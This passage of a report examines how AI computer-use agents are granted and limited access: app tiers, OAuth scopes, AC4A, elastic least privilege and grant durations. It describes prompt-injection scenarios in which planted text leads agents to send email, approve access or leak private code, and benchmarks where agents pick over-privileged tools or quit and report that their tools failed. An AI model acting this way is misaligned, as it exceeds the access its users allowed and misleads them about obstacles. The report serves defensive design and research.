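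The general permission level can matter more than the app list. TechFinitive reports a bug in which Codex, while trying to set up a temporary directory, deleted the folder that holds all of a Mac user's personal files. According to OpenAI, the bug affected only computers where the user had chosen "Full access". That setting lets the agent edit any file and run commands without approval, so a carefully chosen app list would not have prevented the deletion.

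Companies can set stricter limits than individual users can. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes controls that let an administrator block every app by default and then allow a few. If an allow rule and a block rule match the same app, the block applies, and employees can't override it. The administrator can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals. For ordinary Windows programs, a rule has to identify the verified publisher and product, because someone could rename another program to match a filename.

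OpenAI's system processes these policies from top to bottom. When a policy marked "Stops after match" matches, the system skips every policy below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. An administrator who writes a policy with this setting for the finance team could therefore accidentally remove the company's general blocks for that team.

Other companies use similar basic controls. GitHub (2026) released computer use for Copilot, its coding assistant, as an opt-in preview. Copilot asks before it controls an app, and users can review or reset the apps they have chosen to always allow. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an agent that works in user-chosen apps in an isolated background window and asks for approval before key actions. Asking separately for each app has become the usual design, while Claude's tiers, which limit the agent further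 within an approved app, are less common.

### What an agent can learn by looking

View-only access still lets an agent read everything the app displays. If a browser shows a medical result, the screenshot sent to the model includes it. Anthropic warns that Claude can see any information visible on the screen or in approved apps, including other people's private information.

An agent can also use information from one app to act in another. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports Google's warning that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes people enter when they log in. These codes are supposed to show that the account's owner is present. If an agent can read a code in a messaging app and type it into a login form, it can pass that check without the owner.

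Prompt injection works through view-only access too. Suppose Claude is viewing a web page with hidden instructions while it has full control of a mail app. It can't click anything on the page, but it could follow the instructions by sending an email. Each tier works as designed, but the tiers don't account for dangerous combinations.

Claude Code reduces the exposure by hiding other apps' windows while it works, and it restores them when it finishes. It can't hide anything inside the approved app, so a mail app still shows messages that have nothing to do with the task.

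Anthropic has since made Claude work in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later, which leaves the pointer and keyboard free for the user. Claude asks the first time a task in each session needs the full screen. Users can instead let Claude take over the screen by choosing a setting called "Full control", confusingly also the name of the highest access tier. Anthropic still advises people to close sensitive files and apps before they start.

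OpenWork reads and captures a selected window instead of the whole display, and it masks standard password fields. The masking depends on the app marking those fields correctly, and a custom-built password box may not be marked.

### How an approved app affects others

Apps on a desktop constantly open files and links in one another, so an agent can affect an app that the user never approved. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and Chrome may open even though the user hasn't approved it. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

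Opening a link can cause harm by itself. Some links confirm a request or cancel a subscription as soon as the page loads. A web address can also carry information, so an agent that opens an address written by an attacker could send private data to the attacker's site without seeing the page.

A user's own blocklist has the same weakness. Anthropic says Claude can't interact directly with a denied app but may still affect it through an allowed one. In Finder, for example, an agent could delete files that a denied app depends on, or move a document into a folder that a cloud storage app uploads automatically. The upload would send the document off the computer even though the agent never touched the storage app.

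The command-line version of Claude Code has another gap because it uses the Screen Recording permission of the terminal app it runs in. In principle, Claude could capture the screen with a shell command, and the image would include windows from apps it had never requested access to. Claude's app prompts cover only its screen-control tool, so the rules for shell commands would be the only safeguard.

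A list of approved apps limits where an agent can click and type, but it doesn't reliably show everything the agent can change. It is most reliable for a self-contained app such as a calculator and least reliable for apps that mainly open or move things, such as Finder and mail apps.

### Why agents try connectors first

In Cowork, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen last. Claude Code has a similar order, with shell commands after connectors and a separate tool for testing iPhone apps. OpenAI also tells users to prefer a plugin or an MCP server when the app has one.

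Anthropic says it favors connectors mainly for speed and reliability. Claude can fetch messages through a Slack connector in seconds, while finding them by clicking through the Slack app takes much longer and leads to more errors.

Connectors also make permissions easier to enforce. A connector call specifies an operation, such as reading a channel or sending a message, so a permission monitor can allow reading and refuse sending. On the screen, both are clicks in the same app. A connector can also return only the requested messages, whereas a screenshot includes whatever else is in the window.

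Work done through the screen can also be harder to check afterward. Codex's review pane shows changes to a project's files, but OpenAI notes that changes made through desktop apps may not appear there until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks them.

These advantages depend on the connector having narrow rights. The GitHub assistant with about 40 tools had a connector, but it could still write to every repository its user could access. An agent that could only view GitHub's website in a browser could not change anything there. Blocking an app on the computer also does not block the agent's access to the app's online service. If a user adds Slack to Claude's blocklist but leaves the Slack connector on, Claude cannot use the Slack window but can still reach Slack through the connector.

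## Limiting access to cloud accounts to the task at hand

When Claude reads Slack through a connector, the messages come from Slack's servers, so the operating system's file permissions don't control which ones it gets. The same is true of email, calendars and files stored online. What an agent can do in an online account depends mainly on how it got into the account.

### Tokens, scopes and signed-in browsers

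A connector usually accesses an account using an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request instead of a password. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an account. When the user connects the account, the service lists the scopes the app requests, named sets of operations such as reading mail or managing calendars. If the user agrees, the service issues a token with those scopes and refuses requests outside them.

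The service refuses requests outside the agent's scope whatever the model does, but it also determines how narrow a scope can be. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) reports 14 scopes for Gmail and 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Even so, a scope usually covers one kind of operation across a whole account. A scope for reading files, for example, doesn't limit the agent to the files it needs or end its access when the job is finished.

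A token can list the actions and resources allowed for a single task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a token like this with one that has no limits on either. The service checks each request against the list, and the model can't add to the list. The researchers supplied the permitted actions, so the experiment doesn't show how software would work them out from a user's request.

An agent in a browser where the user is already signed in has no scopes of its own, so it can do almost anything the user could do there, including granting access to others. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text planted on a page could make browser agents approve access not mentioned in their task, unless the service compared the request with the task.

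### The permission a calendar task needs

An agent asked to add one event to a calendar only needs permission to create an event on that day. Agents typically get enough access to also create events on any other day, read the whole calendar and change existing events. Sharma and Grossman (2026) use this example in *AC4A* to introduce a research prototype that grants much narrower permissions.

A less obvious risk is that an agent told to find time for a meeting might delete an existing event to make space. An agent with read-only access to the calendar would have to report that the day was full.

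In AC4A, each permission pairs a resource with an action. The calendar app arranges its contents as a tree of years, months and days, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June but nothing in July. The usual actions are read, write and create. Because create is separate from write, an agent can be allowed to add an event without being able to change or delete existing ones.

When an agent calls the calendar's programming interface (API), AC4A intercepts the call. A function supplied by the app's developer determines the required permission from the values in the call. For example, a call with a start date of 1 January and an end date of 31 January requires permission to read the calendar for January. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call requires. If any are left over, it blocks the call and shows the user the missing permissions.

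For an agent that uses a browser, AC4A applies the same permissions to parts of the page. A configuration file links page elements to resources and actions. For example, the file for Outlook's web calendar takes the month from the page's month selector and marks the Save button as a write. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over everything the agent lacks permission for. An agent with permission only to read June 2026 sees June's events, while July and the Save button stay covered. Claude's view-only tier for browsers can't do this, because it leaves everything in the window visible.

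Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights once it had read access to them, but AC4A blocked the booking until the user allowed it to book one specific flight, Delta 1847. The agent then needed another permission to read the credit card. The same set of permissions worked for an agent using APIs and for one using web pages. The requests were chosen to hit the permission limits, so these demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

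The authors consider the mappings the biggest practical weakness. Somebody has to write one for each app and keep it up to date. The authors wrote the Outlook mapping without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. A wrong mapping can block legitimate work or expose things the user never approved. Page elements that match no rule stay visible, so if Outlook added a panel with next week's appointments, the agent could probably read it until someone updated the mapping.

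AC4A has no simple way to express some limits, such as allowing only purchases under $200. It also can't stop an agent from inferring information beyond what it is allowed to read. For example, an agent with access only to this week's calendar can see that an event repeats weekly and infer that it will happen next week too.

AC4A enforces permissions but doesn't determine which ones to grant. The researchers created the four grants for the flight booking by hand. Most people won't do that for every task, so it matters whether software can work out the permissions from the request.

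### From a request to a set of permissions

An agent asked to "find a free hour on Tuesday and email the time to my accountant" needs to read one day of the calendar and send one message to one address. It doesn't need to read the inbox or change any events. Several research systems try to determine what access a task needs before the agent starts, in roughly four steps.

First, a program separate from the agent should read the user's request. It should not see the web pages and emails the agent will read later, because an attacker could plant text in them to get more access. But people leave out details. "Pay the bill in my inbox" gives neither an amount nor a payee. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system in which services authorize only the operations a task implies, and recommends that the agent fill in such details before submitting the task. But to do so, the agent has to open the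 bill, which an attacker may have written.

Next, the software proposes the smallest set of permissions that would be enough. In *ceLLMate* (2025), a system for browser agents, a website's developer writes the available policies, including ones AC4A can't easily express, such as a maximum purchase price. A model then picks the policies that fit the request and fills in the values. The best models did this with over 94% accuracy, but at that rate an agent that handles 20 requests a day would still get about one wrong set of policies daily.

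A task may not have a single smallest set of sufficient permissions. Xu examined the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that allow each operation, and generated tasks from them. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, at least two sufficient sets were minimal, meaning that neither was contained in the other. For example, an agent can read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either a permission that allows 286 operations, many of which change data, or a read-only permission that allows 565 operations across 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the owner is more worried about damage or leaks.

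Two permissions can both be minimal for a task yet differ widely in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal permission allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Xu offered six models a mix of minimal and larger permission sets for 285 Microsoft tasks. The models picked a minimal set 99% of the time, but 18% of their picks allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. This seems reasonable for a company's administrator, but most home users would have no basis for choosing.

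Third, the system issues credentials for only the chosen permissions. It can create a token with only those scopes, or keep the token away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes both approaches. In the second, a custodian program holds the credentials, checks each request against the grant and performs the operation itself. This is useful when the service has no scope narrow enough for the task. For example, a custodian could hold a token for the whole calendar but let the agent read only Tuesday's events.

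Last, the agent can ask for more permissions if the first set is too small. The official MCP guidance recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting others when needed. Xu tested whether many small requests would add up to more access than one well-planned request, using 23,448 artificial workflows built from Google's tables. Taking the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow in about 99% of cases.

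Deciding whether a request for more access is justified is harder. AC4A can pass the refusal to the user, or have a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. It can also let the model grant the permission itself, but Sharma and Grossman call this mode insecure and recommend it only for experiments or where a log is enough. An agent that has followed a planted instruction will give a plausible reason for requesting more access. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the explanation come from the system that issues credentials, which has information about the task, the access requested and what the agent has already accessed.

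### A test on 600 office tasks

The most detailed test of the first three steps is *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* by Halil Burak Noyan. It uses 600 written requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request is labeled with the permissions it needs, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100.

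The system grants a permission only if the employee's department may have it and the model predicts that the task needs it. A few fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations. To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. An agent with every permission has 31 points of exposure on every task.

Limiting agents by department removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, and nearly all the improvement came from the predictions. The average agent's exposure fell from 31 points to about 22 with department limits and to fewer than 5 with both. Only about half a point of the remaining exposure was access the task didn't need.

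However, the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task required, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%. The error rates are therefore at least as important as this score.

| Method of predicting permissions | Tasks given something they didn't need | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 requests | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |
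| Simple word statistics | 33% | 43% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. The system had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and on average at least 90% of its grants of each permission had to be correct. No setting of any model met both conditions. Stricter settings for RoBERTa reduced unneeded access but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Looser settings for Haiku lowered that share to 10% but granted many more unnecessary permissions.

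A one-in-five chance that the agent stops because it lacks a permission is probably too high for an office worker. It would matter less if the agent could ask for the missing permission and get it quickly, but then the user would have to answer prompts again.

Unneeded grants and mistaken denials also have different causes. The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would help more than a better model. In a trial that Noyan calls hypothetical, using a fixed list of allowed cases to decide on external email lowered both error rates. The mistaken denials were spread over 12 permissions and had no obvious fix. Finer permissions might increase them, since the model would have more permissions to leave out.

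The fixed rules made no difference on the test tasks, because the model never granted a forbidden combination. With the model switched off, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Data analysts, for example, lost web access because their department could also read uploaded files, even when the task involved no upload.

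The test probably overstates how well the system performs. All the requests were legitimate, and Noyan warns that the model will grant too much if an attacker alters the request. The same six departments appeared in training and testing, so the model may have learned their habits. The permissions also cover whole tools, so an agent correctly given permission to read email can read the entire mailbox, and that access isn't counted as excess in the 84.4% figure.

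Other research has found the same two errors. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces 120 command-line tasks in which a model has to write down which files an agent may read, change or run. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which summarizes the results, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they didn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues that researchers should report wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks the systems stop.

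### Elastic least privilege

Predictions made at the start of a task about what access it needs will often be wrong, so in October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent's access expands during the task and then shrinks again. The agent starts with a small baseline of access. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent may obtain without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can borrow access for a limited time, and holding access uses up a budget that refills slowly.

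There is also a ceiling of combinations that no budget can buy, chiefly private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside.

The price per minute is

cost = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*),

where the sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight *w* reflects power: in the paper's example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of the three dangerous properties present, *s* is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third outright.

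In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public GitHub repository. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. A thrifty agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six minutes at a slightly higher price and returns both, spending 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

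In a simulated attack, a planted message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, each of which uses more of its budget than the last, and then has too little left for a ninth. The owner then gets a single request covering 22 repositories, which ought to look suspicious because the task was to summarize public issues. The ceiling blocks the attempt to publish, even after the agent has lost access to the private code.

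The ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read and for how long. The authors acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. They say that if misuse of some access can't be undone, the ceiling should govern that access or each use should need approval. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and the simulation isn't evidence that the model works in practice.

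The scheme also depends on every route to the account passing through the system that issues credentials. That system could not track access through a signed-in browser or a token stored inside a tool. Some ordinary work, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one, would also need special handling.

The newest part of the proposal is that the agent sees the prices. Earlier schemes charged people for risky access, and in one case the designers worried that budget decisions would burden users. A model can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but it may not choose the cheaper access.

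### Why agents pick stronger tools than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated test called ToolPrivBench. Each scenario has a task and six tools, all of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more power than necessary, for example because they use administrator rights or skip a safety check. Six of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of 544 scenarios, which is the finding the elastic proposal cites.

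In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal HR form, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database.

The ordinary tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to finish. Yang and colleagues count a scenario against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

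The 30% figure mostly describes what agents do when tools fail, which is still a realistic concern because online services often fail briefly. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so after one failure in 13 and after two failures in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and also tested two of the Qwen models without any errors. Those two used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios, compared with about 60% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

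In another respect, the figure is too low. The test doesn't penalize an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool works on a second attempt. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 switched too early in 18% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87%.

Newer models have the problem too. *FORTIS* (2026), a similar benchmark, covers ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes the over-privilege in *FORTIS*'s results as substantial.

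General safety training doesn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at limiting privilege worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested the idea behind the elastic proposal more directly by adding an unenforced cost label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". On Qwen3.5-397B, early switching fell from 38% to 19%, but the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool barely changed, from 19% to 22%, because the model mostly tried more of the ordinary tools before switching. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, it completed 51% of tasks without a powerful tool.

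Labels are easy to add and seem worthwhile, but even with them, an agent with access to a powerful tool will sometimes use it needlessly. The researchers recommend using labels alongside enforcement. The experiment had no budget that could run out, so that part of the elastic proposal remains untested.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or extra instructions it finished only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported that they had all failed, although a second try would have worked.

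## One action, one session or always: how long a grant lasts

Under elastic least privilege, an agent pays more the longer it keeps its access. Today's products have no such charge. The user presses a button such as "Allow once", "Allow for this session" or "Always allow", usually mid-task and without knowing what the agent will do next.

### The four durations

Suppose an agent is working through a folder of receipts, and the thirteenth contains planted text telling it to send money to a stranger. The damage depends on which of the agent's grants are still in effect and what they cover.

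A one-action grant starts when the user approves a particular action and ends when the agent has completed it. Permission to read one receipt doesn't extend to the next, so a misled agent can't reuse earlier approvals and has to ask again before each new action. This works only if the software ties the approval to the exact action, including the file, recipient or amount.

A session grant starts when the user approves something during a conversation or run, and ends when that conversation or run does. Until then, the agent can use it any number of times. If the agent is misled partway through, it can still take any action the user has already approved in that session, even for purposes the user never had in mind.

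A timed grant starts at approval and ends after a set period. It can run out in the middle of a task or outlast the session. A misled agent can use the grant until it expires, and copying a folder can take seconds, so cutting the period from an hour to ten minutes does little against a fast attack. A shorter grant helps more with access that the user has forgotten about.

A persistent grant lasts until someone removes it. It covers later tasks as well as the current one, so a web page that the agent reads months from now could exploit an approval the user gave today.

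A grant's duration determines how often the software asks the user, but a permission monitor can check every action however long the grant lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for authorizing each action separately, with the time and session as part of each decision, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. Google's *Request runtime permissions* similarly tells Android developers to check for a permission every time an app performs an operation that needs it. A session grant for one folder might therefore involve one prompt and hundreds of checks, any of which could block access to a file outside the folder.

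### What the products offer

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Some proposals borrow the choices "Always", "Once" and "Never" from phones. Shipped products offer various combinations of these, and the permissions granted by two buttons with similar names can last for quite different lengths of time.

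| Product | What the user can choose | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, controlling an app | Allow for this session, or deny | With the session, or after 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch |
| Claude, acting on a site in its browser pane | Allow once, always allow, or deny | After the action, or when the user revokes the saved approval |
| Codex, using an app | Allow, or always allow | "Always allow" ends when the user removes the app from a list; OpenAI states no end for a plain approval |
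| Windows preview, six personal folders | Allow always, ask every time, or never allow | "Allow always" ends when the user changes the setting; "ask every time" brings a new prompt at the next request |
| macOS 27.3 beta | A standing permission, or ask every time | A standing permission ends when the user removes it; "ask every time" brings a new prompt at the next request |
| Android 11 and later, for location, microphone and camera | Several options, including "Only this time" | "Only this time" ends soon after the app leaves the screen, with one exception |

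Dispatch is a standing conversation with Claude that the user can send tasks to from a phone. Claude can start a coding session on the user's computer if it decides a task needs one. In those sessions, permission to use each app expires after 30 minutes, and Claude has to ask again. Anthropic doesn't explain the shorter limit, but the likely reason is that someone sending tasks from a phone isn't watching the computer's screen. The phone gets a notification when Claude needs approval, so an expired grant need not delay the work for long.

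Users can make a persistent grant without realizing it, just by changing a setting. Claude Code's permission modes range from Manual, where Claude asks before each edit or command, to Auto, where background safety checks replace most prompts. According to Anthropic, the app remembers the chosen mode for each folder, so someone who switches to Auto to finish one job will start in Auto the next time they open that folder. The exception is Plan mode, where Claude explores and proposes a plan without editing the source code, which lasts only for the current session.

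Under Microsoft's principles, agent privileges should be "time bound", but none of the three options in the Windows preview expires after a set time. A user who wants to give an agent access to their folders for the afternoon has to choose "Allow always" and remember to change it back.

It is also unclear how much one approval covers under "ask every time". Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, quotes Apple's notice to developers, which describes an option for apps to ask "every time they require access", but he struggled to match the notice to the screens in System Settings. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* presents the option as the alternative to granting access indefinitely. An agent may click hundreds of times in one task, and a prompt for every click would make it useless, so one approval probably covers a longer stretch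 of work. Whether that stretch is a minute or a day makes a big difference if someone misleads the agent.

Codex has one grant that is much narrower than its app approvals. If the user turns on a feature called locked use, Codex can operate apps after the Mac's screen has locked, on a task the user starts from another device. Before it unlocks the Mac, Codex checks that the attempt belongs to an active computer-use turn. The authorization is short-lived and covers only that attempt. Codex hides the desktop on every display while it works, and if somebody touches the keyboard or mouse, it locks the Mac again and waits for the user to unlock it by hand. Access can therefore end when someone touches the Mac, as well as when time runs out.

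### Android's "Only this time"

Phone makers dealt with grant duration years before agent developers did. Android 10 let people share their location with an app only while they were using it, and about half chose this option when offered it, according to Android Police's *Android 11 will step up privacy with temporary permissions and scoped storage* (2020). Android 11 then added one-time permissions for location, the microphone and the camera.

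Android's "Only this time" option lets an app use a permission more than once. According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, a guide for Android developers, the app can use the data for as long as it is visible, so one approval of the camera could cover dozens of photos. After the user switches to another app, access continues for "a short period of time". CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) put this at less than a minute, a rough figure from one developer's testing. He later traced another problem from the same post to his development software.

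The exception is an app that starts a foreground service, a task that keeps running after the user leaves the app, such as turn-by-turn navigation. The app keeps access until the service stops. The next time the user opens the app and it requests the camera, Android shows the permission prompt again.

By the definitions above, this is a short session grant that ends when the app goes out of view. On a phone, that is a reasonable sign that the user has finished with the app. This rule would work badly for a computer-use agent, which often runs in a background window so that the user can do something else. The grant could end while the agent was halfway through the job.

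Android also gives refusals a duration. If a user denies the same permission more than once, the system treats the refusal as permanent and stops showing the prompt. Lasting refusals matter even more for agents, because a model can ask again with a new reason and a tired user may eventually agree. "Never allow" on Windows and Claude's list of denied apps both keep a refusal in force without another prompt.

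### Matching the duration to the risk

Companies and researchers have published some advice on when a grant should be short, though each source covers only part of the problem.

OpenAI's advice depends mostly on whether the user is present. It tells users to stay at the computer when Codex handles payments, credentials, or settings for accounts, security, privacy or networks, and to avoid tasks that involve secrets unless they can approve each step. It recommends "Always allow" only for apps they trust Codex to operate automatically in future tasks. Microsoft focuses on how sensitive the data is. Its principles would let an agent access data like credit card details only in specific contexts the user has authorized, such as a single action or website. The elastic proposal also takes reversibility into account, with its stricter rule for access whose misuse nobody can undo.

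Frequent requests are a reason to make grants last longer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent often needs several pieces of a user's data to answer one query. Asking about each one, as phones do, can wear people out. Asking for everything at installation doesn't work either, because nobody knows at that point what the agent will need.

The rest of this advice is inference from these sources and from how agents work.

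Reversibility should probably be the first consideration in deciding how long a grant lasts, because a prompt before the action is a person's last chance to stop a mistake they can't undo. Payments, sent messages and permanent deletions call for one-action grants. So do most actions that affect other people, who don't see the prompt and may not know an agent is involved. A typical task has only a few steps like this. An agent sending 200 invoices is an exception, but the user could review the whole batch and approve it as one action.

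Reading is harder to classify because it changes nothing on the computer but can't be undone. If an agent has to sort 300 medical letters, short grants would suit such sensitive material, but the user would have to approve many of them. In cases like this, it is better to narrow the grant's scope than to shorten its duration. The user can move the letters into a separate folder and give the agent access to that folder for one session. Even a persistent grant for a folder that holds only receipts may be safer than a session grant for the whole Documents folder.

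Whether an agent reads untrusted content affects which grants should be open at the same time. An agent that reads incoming email shouldn't also hold an open grant to send money, because any message could contain a planted instruction. If it needs both, it is safer to ask for permission to pay when the payment is due, and to show the user the payee and amount.

The user's absence is a reason for shorter grants, because nobody is there to notice a mistake, but also for longer ones, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. For Dispatch, Anthropic shortens the grant and sends the prompt to the user's phone, but that doesn't help with a job that runs at three in the morning. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that scheduled agents run without a user present and so depend on approvals that persist from one run to the next. For these jobs, most of the protection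 has to come from limiting what the grant covers. An agent that backs up one folder every night can reasonably keep access to that folder, but one that pays bills should prepare the payments and leave them for the user to approve in the morning.

### A monthly expense claim

To see how much it matters how long a grant lasts, suppose an agent spends 90 minutes once a month preparing somebody's expense claim. It reads 25 receipts in one folder, uses the camera once to photograph a paper receipt, and makes one payment to settle the company card.

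| Grants | Prompts in each run | Prompts in the first year | Hours the folder is open in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action grants for everything | 27 | 324 | Only during each read |
| Session grant for the folder, one-action grants for the camera and payment | 3 | 36 | 18 |
| Persistent grants for all three | 3 in the first run, then none | 3 | 8,760 |

If every grant covers only one action, the user gets a prompt about every three minutes. Twenty-five of the 27 prompts are for actions the user effectively approved by asking for the claim. If the payment comes last, the user will have approved 26 harmless requests before seeing the important one, and may well approve it without reading it.

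The mixed arrangement removes 24 of those prompts and keeps the two about the camera and the payment. The user loses very little protection. The removed prompts would have helped if the agent had tried to open something else in the folder, such as a payslip, but it is easier to keep payslips in another folder.

Letting the agent use the camera and make payments for the whole session would also take three prompts, because it does each only once. When an action happens only once, a one-action grant adds no prompts, so there is no reason to approve a longer one.

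Persistent grants save 33 prompts in the first year compared with the mixed arrangement, but all three grants stay open for 8,760 hours a year to cover 18 hours of work, about 0.2% of that time. If the thirteenth receipt contains an instruction to pay a stranger, an agent with a persistent payment grant can do it immediately. Under either of the other arrangements, it has to ask first.

The 8,760 hours overstate the risk somewhat, because an agent can misuse a grant only while it is running. If it did nothing all year but expense claims, a persistent grant for the folder would be exposed for the same 18 hours as a session grant. But most people will use the agent for other things too. If it ran for four hours a day, a misleading web page could lead it to the receipts, the camera or the payment account during any of 1,460 hours a year. An attacker who takes over the agent software can use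 the grants without waiting for the user to start a task.

Timed grants fall between the other options. With a 30-minute limit like the one in Dispatch, the agent would need to ask for the folder three times, for a total of five prompts per run. A two-hour grant would need only the original three prompts and would keep the folder open for 24 hours a year. That is six hours more than the session grant in the table, but the two-hour grant ends even if the user forgets to close the conversation. A timed grant is probably the best choice for a job of fairly predictable length.

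These durations apply only to the agent's own permission system. The Mac's camera permission stays on between claims unless the user turns it off in System Settings each time, and few people will do that every month.

### When a session lasts for days

The 18 hours in the table apply only if the session ends when the claim is finished. Claude Code sessions have no stated maximum length, and Claude can summarize a long conversation and carry on. Cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers by default, continue after the user closes the app or shuts down the computer. Approvals to control apps matter mainly in sessions on the user's own machine, but those sessions can also stay open as long as the desktop app is running.

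People evidently leave agent conversations open. Microsoft lists a known issue in which Windows won't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, and tells users to close the conversation or quit Copilot.

A session is a poor unit for permissions because a conversation can continue after the job is done. Suppose the user approves access to the receipts folder on Monday for an expense claim. On Wednesday, a colleague saves a payroll spreadsheet there. On Thursday, the user returns to the same conversation and asks the agent to research hotels, which involves reading dozens of unfamiliar web pages. Monday's approval was sensible, but it still applies without the user being asked again, and it now exposes payroll data to an agent that the author of any of those pages can try to mislead.

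Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem as consent outliving its context, meaning that a grant can be the minimum when the user gives it and become excessive later without anyone changing it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes task persistence, which lets an agent pause and resume its work, from authority persistence, which lets it keep its credentials or permission to act. An agent with only task persistence could remember on Thursday where it had got to with the hotels but would still have to ask again for the folder. The paper also warns that an agent which repeatedly changes live systems may run into new policies, outdated assumptions or people whom the work didn't affect at the start.

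Researchers have given relatively little attention to how long grants should last. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, and only 72 dealt with authority. Many of the mechanisms in the survey grant and check permissions, but almost none withdraw them dynamically or let them expire. There is also little evidence on how agents behave over long periods, since most of the results examined in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* come from tasks with a clear end.

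One alternative is to end access when the task ends. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes preferences that users could express to agents. Under one, the agent may not stay in the user's environment after it finishes the task, so the system removes its access, its integrations with other software and its scheduled jobs. The user has to invoke or install the agent again to use it further. Two milder preferences let the agent stay, but one forbids it to start new activity without being asked, and the other forbids it to extend into new apps, devices and roles.

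This fits the expense claim well, because the grant for the folder would close on Monday afternoon. But it is hard to tell when a task is over. If the agent decides, a misled agent can keep working. If users have to press a button, they will forget. Some tasks, such as keeping an inbox tidy, have no obvious end. Claude's desktop app already notifies the user when a coding session finishes a task, so it has at least a rough signal for closing grants. A time limit could close the grant if that signal never comes. Researchers have also begun testing systems that withdraw access during a task, once the step that needed it is over.

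Until products offer this, users can get much of the benefit by starting a new session for each job. In Claude, a new session resets the approvals for controlling apps but keeps the connectors, the sites marked "Always allow" and the remembered permission mode.

### How short grants turn into permanent ones

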